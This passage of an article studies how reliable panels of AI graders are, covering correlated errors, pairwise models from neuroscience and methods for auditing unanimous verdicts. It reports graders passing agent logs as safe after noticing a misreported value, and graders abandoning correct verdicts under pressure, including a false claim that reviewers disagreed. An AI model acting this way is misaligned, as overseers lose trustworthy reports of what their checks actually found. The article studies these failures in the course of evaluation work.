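Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous answers. A developer could not have predicted that rate from either the panel's mean error correlation or its 2.18 effective votes.

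### Why a larger panel may not help

Panel D has the better majority vote when there are five graders, despite its worse unanimous verdicts. Panel C overtakes it at 11.

| Graders | Majority right in panel C | Majority right in panel D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| 11 | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| Very many | 100% | 91.7% |

On any one item, the share of graders who are right approaches $p$ as the panel grows. As a result, the majority in a large panel is right on every item where $p$ is above one half and wrong on every item where it is below. In panel C, $p$ is never below one half, even though half of the items are fairly hard. In panel D, $p$ is below one half on 8.3% of items, and adding graders makes the majority more likely to get those items wrong. The majority's accuracy in panel D peaks at 92.1% with 13 graders and then falls towards 91.7%.

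Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI graders existed. To make a critical program more reliable, engineers can have several teams write it separately and let the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled such systems by giving each input its own probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. They proved that the versions fail independently only if this probability is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

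In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single version fails on about 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. In another example, the system is most reliable with seven versions, and adding more makes it less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together, and panels C and D support that doubt.

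They also found a condition under which a majority vote is always at least as reliable as a single version. In terms of graders, $p$ must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition "tendency to competence" and proposes it as a more realistic premise for jury theorems. Panel D violates it, since $p$ is 0.30 on some items and never 0.70. Five graders still do better than one there, so the condition is not necessary.

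Mixing different kinds of grader can help if different items mislead them. Suppose graders 1 and 2 have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being right on an item. If they vote independently on each item, the chance that both are wrong is

$$E[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)]=(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(p_1,p_2).$$

The covariance is positive when both graders find the same items hard, and negative when the items one finds hard are easy for the other. With negative covariance, they fail together less often than independent graders would. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way, and shows that developing software versions by different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Choosing AI graders from different companies does not reliably have this effect, because Kohli found that errors were almost as correlated between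 graders from different companies as between graders from the same company.

### Counting unanimous and split votes

Researchers usually look for higher-order interactions by fitting the pairwise model and comparing its predictions with statistics the fit did not use. Lee and colleagues compared the numbers of unanimous and split court decisions. Witteveen and Bauer checked correlations among triplets of squares on Scrabble boards, which their pairwise model reproduced well. For five graders, the simplest check is to count how many verdicts are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2.

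The table shows this check for five independent graders who are each right on 80% of items, and for panels C and D. Here the model is fitted to the votes without true labels. Its couplings are $J=0.204$ for the independent graders, as in the earlier comparison of panels A and B, and 0.240 for C and D.

| Split | Independent graders | Pairwise model of their votes | Panel C | Panel D | Pairwise model for C and D |
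|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 35.2% | 44.8% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 32.0% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 30.4% | 27.0% | 19.4% | 24.5% |

The model fits the independent graders badly, predicting too many unanimous verdicts and too few with a single dissenter, even though the graders' errors are independent. This happens because the true label affects all five votes at once. The model represents that effect only through couplings between pairs, which doesn't reproduce the higher-order pattern.

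Whether the model overestimates or underestimates unanimity isn't a reliable sign of shared error either. It overestimates unanimity both for the independent graders, whose unanimous verdicts are wrong 0.1% of the time, and for panel D, whose unanimous verdicts are wrong 3.4% of the time. It underestimates unanimity for panel C, whose error rate falls between them at 0.6%.

A pairwise model can fit a panel's votes perfectly even when the panel is useless. Five graders with couplings of exactly 0.204 will be unanimous on 35.2% of items, as the model predicts, even if they respond only to the length of the answer. If length is unrelated to correctness, their unanimous verdicts will be right half the time.

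The counts of splits contain information that the pairs lack. About 150 items would be enough to tell panel C's votes from panel D's. But the counts can't show whether $p$ is above or below one half on a given kind of item. If $p$ were 0.70 instead of 0.30 on panel D's misleading items, the whole vote table would stay the same, but the error rate of unanimous verdicts would fall from 3.4% to 0.07%.

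A developer who has true labels can run the check on errors instead of votes. Independent graders whose accuracy doesn't vary by item then pass the check, because their errors have no couplings. For both panel C and panel D, the pairwise model of the errors predicts that all five graders will be wrong on about 8 items in 1,000. The actual number would be about 3 in panel C and 14 in panel D.

### What neuroscientists learned from the same model

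The pairwise model became popular in neuroscience because it worked surprisingly well. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina during films of natural scenes. They divided the recordings into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each, producing a table much like a table of votes.

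Most pairs of cells were weakly correlated, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the cells fired in the same window several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so about once every three weeks. A pairwise model accounted for most of that difference, and it captured about 90% of the total correlation in groups of ten cells.

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that small groups make such models look better than they are. They measured the share of the total correlation that the pairs miss, $\Delta_N$. For a group of $N$ cells that each fire in a small share $\nu$ of the windows,

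$$\Delta_N\approx g\,(N-2)\,\nu,$$

where $g$ depends on the correlations among pairs and triplets but not on $N$. The formula holds when $N\nu$ is much smaller than 1. In that range three cells seldom fire together, so there is little for a pairwise model to miss. A good fit is then almost guaranteed and says nothing about larger groups. By their estimate, $N\nu$ was about 0.35 in the retina experiment, which made it hard to justify extending the result to large populations.

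For graders, an error can be treated as a spike. If nine graders are each wrong on 2% of items, $N\nu=0.18$, and a pairwise model would probably fit their errors well whatever caused them, because triple errors are too rare to affect the measure of fit much. Yet triple errors are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Kohli's nine models were wrong on about 30% of the MNLI items, well outside this range.

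Roudi and colleagues suggest a test that would also work for graders. It involves fitting the model to groups of three, four, five and more, and plotting the misfit against group size. If the misfit is still rising in proportion to $N-2$, the fit gives no information about how a larger panel would behave.

Shared causes can produce correlations that pairs don't account for, especially in large groups. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (Macke, Opper and Bethge, 2010) studies model neurons that don't affect one another. Each receives an input, partly shared with the others, and fires when the input is above a threshold. With a firing probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, pairs account for 98.7% of the total correlation among five neurons, but only 57% in a very large population. In groups of five, raising the pairwise correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 made the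 higher-order part, which pairs don't account for, about ten times as large.

Their analysis also shows what a pairwise model does in a very large population of identical units. It allows only two levels of activity, at

$$r=\tfrac12\pm\sqrt{\tfrac14-\mu+\mu^2+c},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activity and $c$ is the covariance between two units, both in 0/1 coding. Panels C and D have $\mu=0.8$ and $c=0.0225$ if 1 stands for a correct vote. The model would therefore expect 83.5% of graders to be right on some items and 16.5% on the others. To match the average accuracy, 94.7% of items must be at the higher level, so the model puts the limit of majority accuracy at 94.7% for both panels. The real limits are 100% and 91.7%.

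The pairwise model works better when votes are evenly balanced between pass and fail. Macke and colleagues found that in large populations it stays close to their common-input model when the firing probability is near one half. It is therefore a reasonable summary of how often such a panel agrees, but not of how often the agreement is correct.

Later work supports both the warning about common causes and the doubts about good fits. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) found that common input also produces strong higher-order correlations in more realistic model neurons. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that pairwise models approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well. A good fit may therefore be weak evidence about how a particular system works, because strongly coupled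 systems may generally produce one.

### When more agreement lowers confidence

In panel D, a unanimous verdict becomes more reliable as the panel grows. It is wrong 1.6% of the time with nine graders, compared with 3.4% with five. This is because graders agree less on misleading items, where each gives the wrong verdict 70% of the time, than on ordinary items, where each gives the right verdict 84.5% of the time.

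The opposite happens if whatever misleads the graders also makes them agree more than usual. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, use the example of a police identity parade. Based on an experiment with eyewitnesses, they give each witness a 52% chance of picking out a guilty suspect and a 13.3% chance of picking out an innocent one. They suppose that 1% of parades are biased, for example because the suspect stands out from the others in the line. In a biased parade, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

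When $n$ witnesses all choose the suspect, the odds of guilt are multiplied by

$$\frac{0.99\times0.52^n+0.01\times0.9^n}{0.99\times0.133^n+0.01\times0.9^n}.$$

If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, one witness identifying the suspect raises it to 79%, and three who agree raise it to 93.8%. The probability then falls to 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten. A long run of agreement is so unlikely in a fair parade that it suggests the parade was biased, in which case the witnesses' choices carry no information about guilt.

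Gunn and colleagues stress that no number of unanimous witnesses can give 95% certainty in this example, but that result depends on the 50% prior. If other evidence had raised the probability of guilt to 56% before the parade, three unanimous witnesses would be enough. The peak at three witnesses doesn't depend on the prior, as long as biased parades are equally common for guilty and innocent suspects.

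This result depends on the 1% rate of bias, which is a prior rather than a measurement. If only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, the evidence is strongest when five witnesses agree, although ten who agree are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 1%.

They use the same reasoning to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges, usually 23 in capital cases, voted to condemn him. Given their estimates of the judges' error rates and a 1% chance that the proceedings were biased, guilt is almost certain when 17 judges vote to condemn, but its probability is only about 59% when all 23 do. They acknowledge that judges who talk to each other are not independent, so the exact figures are unlikely to be right.

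The first section's example has the same structure. Its graders are right 80% of the time, except on the one item in a hundred whose polished style makes them all pass it. If good and bad items are equally common, the odds that a unanimously passed item is good fall from 36 to 1 with four graders to 12 to 1 with ten and about 2 to 1 with twenty. A vote of 16 to 4 to pass would give odds of about 17 million to 1, because in this example a split vote shows that polish did not cause the passes.

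Real panels are unlikely to behave so neatly. The decline is much gentler if some items are easy. Suppose that one item in five is so clear that each grader is right 99% of the time, and that polish affects one item in a hundred. Twenty passes then give odds of 18 to 1 that the work is good, since easy items account for most of the unanimous verdicts on good work. Gunn and colleagues also point out that if a biased procedure still provides a little information, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as evidence accumulates.

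It is an empirical question whether more agreement among AI graders ever means their answer is less likely to be correct. In Kohli's panel of nine, unanimous answers were more reliable than split ones overall. But the split answers include both those with one dissenter and those with much closer votes, so this comparison doesn't show whether answers with one dissenter were more reliable than unanimous ones.

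## What evidence beyond the votes shows whether a unanimous panel really checked?

To learn why a panel agrees, a developer can compare its verdicts with correct answers from another source, or change the items in a way that would affect a real check and a shared habit differently. For example, after a panel passes a well-written exam answer, the developer can alter one figure so that the answer is wrong but reads just as well. Graders that checked the figure should now fail the answer, while graders that responded to the writing will pass it again.

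### Comparing agreement with real outcomes

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested whether AI graders can tell from screenshots which of two versions of a web page won an A/B test. In such a test, a company shows each version to some of its visitors and counts how many buy something or sign up. The winner is a measured result, so graders can't score well just by sharing a human marker's tastes. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which has a product that makes such predictions.

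The main grader, Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 tests. Its majority verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.14 with the real winners, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin then compared three setups with 16 votes per test: Flash, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompt, and Flash with a rewritten prompt.

| Set-ups compared | Kappa between them | Kappa of each with the real winner | Same verdict when both were unanimous |
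|---|---|---|---|
| Flash and Pro | 0.74 | 0.21 and 0.18 | 34 of 34 tests |
| Flash with two prompts | 0.88 | 0.21 and 0.18 | 36 of 36 tests |

The set-ups agreed with each other more than three times as strongly as with the real winners. If Flash's and Pro's votes were independent given the real winner, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the winner. Kappa is close to the correlation here, so the kappa between them would have been about 0.21 × 0.18, or 0.04. Almost all of their agreement must have come from something other than the winner.

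When the Flash and Pro panels were both unanimous, they always chose the same version, but their verdicts had a kappa of only 0.39 with the real winner. Unanimous verdicts from Flash alone had a kappa of 0.31, so the second unanimous panel added little.

Dooskin also calculated that 16 votes from one set-up count as about 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes. The calculation uses the correlation between votes, not between errors, so a low figure doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Votes that were always correct would always agree, so 16 of them would count as one effective vote. The evidence of a shared habit is the votes' poor match with real outcomes.

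In a further trial on 109 other A/B tests, the panel reached 33 unanimous verdicts, of which 25 were right. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31 of the 33. An earlier run had given the same verdict on all 31 tests where Dooskin could compare the two runs. This shows that a panel can repeat its verdicts perfectly without being accurate, though the sample is too small to show that unanimous verdicts are worthless on this task.

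Human judges showed the same pattern. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing judged 50 pairs of pages. Their average kappa with each other was 0.53, but their kappa with the real winners was −0.03. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs.

Even measured outcomes can be unreliable labels. About 44% of the recorded winners came from tests with no statistically significant difference between the versions. When Dooskin kept only the significant results, Flash's kappa fell from 0.14 to 0.11. Dooskin suspects that the graders and the people who compiled the catalogue share beliefs about what ought to win. Both figures are too uncertain to establish this, but the fall does not support the idea that noisy labels were hiding a real skill.

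Strong agreement can also come from a real check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and asked three graders whether AI-written reviews had found them. The graders could consult a record of each planted error, and their votes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. A nearly identical panel judged whether complaints about unaltered papers were justified, without such a record, and its correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. The graders with the record agreed about as strongly as Flash's two prompts, whose agreement had little to do with the truth.

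### Planting errors

Planting errors produces true labels with little effort, because whoever inserts an error knows that the item is now wrong. In *JuryProbe*, Tianxin Zhou and Ruixi Lin took factual claims with known sources and changed a number or a name in each, such as moving the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* from 12 July 2013 to 14 July. Three small graders, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, then judged whether each claim was true without seeing a source. All three accepted the wrong date.

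Every altered claim has the same true label, so correlated misses mean that the graders are not conditionally independent on bad items. Zhou and Lin also measured how often all three graders missed the same error and divided that rate by the product of their separate miss rates, which is the rate expected if misses were independent. They call the ratio false-consensus lift.

| Change to the claim | Average correlation of misses | All three graders miss it | False-consensus lift |
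|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.40 | 19.3% | 2.7 |
| Name | 0.37 | 3.0% | 13.2 |

The correlations for names and numbers are almost the same, but unanimous misses are six times as common for numbers. The lift is higher for names only because independent graders would almost never all miss one. In another set of 296 claims, a single unanimous miss produced a lift of 55. A developer therefore needs to know the rate of unanimous misses as well as the correlation and the lift.

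In tests on held-out claims, the panel unanimously accepted 20.1% of the claims with altered numbers and 27.3% of the true ones. How often a unanimous acceptance is wrong also depends on the share of false claims in real work. At these rates, 42% of unanimous acceptances would be wrong if half of all claims were false, and about 4% if one in twenty were.

Zhou and Lin use a fixed rule to decide when to distrust a panel. They flag it if the correlation of misses is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess of unanimous misses is statistically significant. The same graders then use a trusted source to recheck every claim that a majority of the flagged panel accepted, because rechecking only split votes would miss unanimous mistakes.

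This second check reduced false acceptances from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. The panel still rejected about 40% of true claims, because rejected claims got no second check. Giving the graders a source for every claim would have fixed that too, but it would have taken two to two and a half times as many calls.

The improvement came from the sources, and the rule only decides whether to start using them. The rule didn't flag the panel in any of the ten trials with self-contradictory claims, which the graders could usually reject without help. This avoided looking up sources for 28% of the claims and raised false acceptances only from 0.9% to 1.3%.

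The method depends on good sources. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted sources for scientific claims with the results of a simple keyword search, false acceptances still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. Without sources, a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. Zhou and Lin have not tested current frontier models, and they don't guarantee that a panel is safe if the rule doesn't flag it.

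Graders also can't check information they aren't shown. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct logs of AI agents working in a simulated medical records system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six graders marked the correct and faulty logs separately. Each grader's score was the share of faulty logs it flagged minus the share of matching correct logs it flagged, so a grader that flagged everything would score zero.

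Many of the errors left the agent's final answer unchanged. Graders that saw only the final answer scored about zero on these errors, even though they flagged 56% of the correct logs. Their score rose to 0.81 when they could also see the agent's actions and the system's replies. If graders see only the answer, a unanimous pass can't show that the agent ran the required test.

Combining all six graders helped little because their mistakes overlapped. The best single grader scored 0.81 across all types of planted error, and the combination scored about 0.85. The panel did worst on values that an agent had misreported from the patient's record, and a majority vote caught only 35% of these. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the grader had noticed that a reported value contradicted the record but passed the log anyway. A rule-based program caught 70%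 of the misreported values. Together, the program and the majority vote caught 97% of all the planted errors.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

Planted errors measure how well a panel catches a type of mistake. To test a particular unanimous verdict, a developer can look for evidence against it and see whether that evidence changes the graders' verdicts. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applies this test to multiple-choice medical questions. The panel was eight answers sampled from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so a shared mistake was especially likely. All eight answers initially agreed on 746 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

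For each unanimous answer, the model wrote search queries for evidence that might contradict it, and a search engine retrieved up to eight medical documents. The model then answered eight more times with access to the documents. It was instructed to reconsider its answer but to change it only if the evidence justified doing so.

In one case, all eight answers wrongly attributed a stroke patient's pneumonia to a bacterium that usually infects people outside hospital. The search queries drew attention to the patient's week in hospital, and all eight new answers named the right bacterium.

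Wang and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the challenge removed. In the table, an answer counts as changed if it no longer had a majority of the eight new votes.

| What the model received | Wrong answers that changed | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and a request to reconsider | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and a request to reconsider | 1.0% | 0.2% |
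| A request to reconsider, without documents | 0% | 0% |

The model was evidently responding to the content of the documents, and it changed wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. But it kept 86 of the 100 wrong answers. The rates in the table imply that it kept 705 of the 746 answers, so 12.2% of the answers it kept were wrong, only slightly less than the 13.4% before the challenge. A changed answer is more informative, since about 14 of the 41 answers that changed had been wrong.

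Wang and colleagues combined two measures to decide which unanimous answers to accept: the share of the eight new votes that kept the original answer, and how much the reasons given for the original eight answers support each other. They then used questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, with 95% confidence.

With the error limit set at 15%, the method accepted 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This is an improvement on the 13.4% error rate of unanimous answers overall, but the guarantee is weak because the 15% limit is above that rate. With more calibration questions, the method could also guarantee a 10% limit, but it then accepted only 22% of the answers. The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. It doesn't cover each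 specialty separately, and about 19% of the accepted answers in emergency medicine were wrong.

A grader may also keep its verdict when challenged because it rarely changes any verdict. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged nine frontier models on their verdicts about borderline items, such as possibly toxic comments. The challenges included an expression of doubt, a counterargument and a false claim that three reviewers disagreed. On average, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after a single challenge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. A verdict that survives a challenge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often that grader changes its verdicts when challenged.

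Depending on the type of challenge, 56% to 70% of the changed verdicts moved away from the true label. Wang and colleagues' data show the same pattern: about 27 of the 41 MedQA answers that changed (66%) had been right. Any given wrong answer was more likely to change, but there were far more right answers to begin with. Developers should therefore treat a changed verdict as a reason for a person to look at the item, rather than simply adopting the new verdict.

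The Meta researchers also found that graders changed their verdicts less often on items where more of the nine models had agreed at the start. Unanimous verdicts will therefore tend to survive challenges, and this may be partly because of the habit the challenges are meant to expose. Wang and colleagues' method has a related weakness because the model writes its own search queries, and a blind spot could keep it from looking for the evidence that would correct it. Counter-evidence from a person or an unrelated system would be a harder test.

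### Scoring individual items

Reviewing every unanimous item by hand would defeat the purpose of a panel, so researchers have looked for scores that pick out the riskiest ones. Vote entropy, a common choice, can't rank unanimous items because it is zero whenever all the graders agree, whether they are right or wrong. It applies Shannon's formula to the shares of the panel that pass and fail an item. For six graders, it is 1 bit when they split three to three and 0.65 bits when they split five to one.

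Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use the probabilities a grader assigns to the two answers it compares, instead of its vote. From these they compute a risk score, which needs no true labels. The score rises when the panel's overall preference is close to even, and when a grader's probabilities don't match a prediction based on the other graders. Where the data allow, it also rises if the probabilities shift when the two answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

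In one example, a unanimous panel chose a different answer from the one people preferred. The graders' probabilities were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, which put the item's risk score at 0.97 out of 1. Neither the panel's overall preference nor the match between its graders' probabilities was unusual.

Ba and colleagues also compared items on which exactly the same graders had voted the same way, so the votes could not show which verdicts were wrong. For pairs of one wrong and one right verdict from such a group, their score rated the wrong one as riskier 69% of the time on average over five benchmarks. The figure was 62% for a score based on each grader's own confidence, and vote entropy can do no better than 50%. Over all items, the majority vote was wrong about 27% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the half with the lowest risk scores.

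Sensitivity to the order of the answers is good evidence that graders did not check properly, because the order has no bearing on which answer is better. Stability is much weaker evidence that they did. Graders that all prefer the longer answer will choose it in either position, and if they do so confidently, the item will get a low risk score. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when graders share a bias. A developer can use their score to decide what to review first, but not to estimate how many unanimous verdicts are wrong.

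### Auditing a panel of six

Suppose a developer is auditing six graders that pass or fail pieces of work. Experts should first label a random sample of perhaps 300 items, including unanimous ones, without seeing the votes. If each grader were independently right on 80% of items, only about 79 of the 300 would be unanimous, counting both passes and fails. The developer can then draw more unanimous passes at random until there are at least 100. These extra items should count only towards the error rate of unanimous passes, because using them to fit the couplings would make the graders look more closely coupled than they are.

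Next, the developer fits the pairwise model to the random sample twice, first to the votes alone and then with the true label as an extra spin. The table shows the expected results for six graders like those in panel A, whose votes follow the truth, and for six like those in panel B, whose votes follow a shared impression.

| What the graders read | Coupling between graders, votes only | Coupling between graders, with the true label | Coupling to the truth |
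|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.177 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A shared impression | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.092 |

With 300 items, individual couplings are too uncertain to interpret, so it is better to report their average over the 15 pairs, with a bootstrap interval. If the average stays well above zero once the label is included, this shows that something other than the correct label is making the graders agree. They could share a bias, or they could find the same items hard.

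The error rate on unanimous items is the most useful result of the audit, and the developer should report it separately for passes and fails, with an interval. If the experts find no errors in 100 unanimous passes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. With a true error rate of $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 items is $(1-\epsilon)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when

$$\epsilon=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx2.95\%.$$

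One error would raise this upper bound to 4.7%. By comparison, six independent graders that are each right 80% of the time would be wrong on about one unanimous verdict in 4,100, if good and bad items were equally common. To confirm an error rate that low, experts would have to label about 12,000 unanimous items without finding an error.

The confidence interval should be based on the number of items, not the number of votes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, but the three runs on each prediction model always agreed, so the researchers based their interval on 24 cases. This gave 80% to 99%, whereas treating the 72 runs as independent would have given about 88% to 99%.

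The developer should also plant one error each in copies of correct items and make harmless changes to other copies. The harmless changes show whether the graders react to any alteration. The developer should ideally plant about 100 errors of each important kind. When Zhou and Lin tested their rule on claims with altered names, it flagged the panel in only three of ten trials with 25 altered claims, six with 50 and all ten with 95. The report should state how often all six graders missed an error, alongside the product of their separate miss rates. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so they can't replace the labelled sample.

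The opposite experiment changes an item's length or tone but not its correctness, as Xu and colleagues did with terse and elaborate answers. A consistent shift in the votes is a sign of bias.

If the audit finds too many errors among unanimous passes, adding similar graders is unlikely to help. Checking those passes against source documents or with a rule-based program is more promising, because both add information that the votes didn't contain.

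The audit's results apply only to the models, prompts and type of work it covered. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, while different releases of the MiniMax model changed theirs on 12% to 15%. New kinds of error can matter more than new models. The panel that Zhou and Lin's rule did not flag accepted only 1.3% of self-contradictory claims but 43% of false claims with altered numbers. A developer should therefore repeat the audit with new labels whenever a model, a prompt or the type of work changes.
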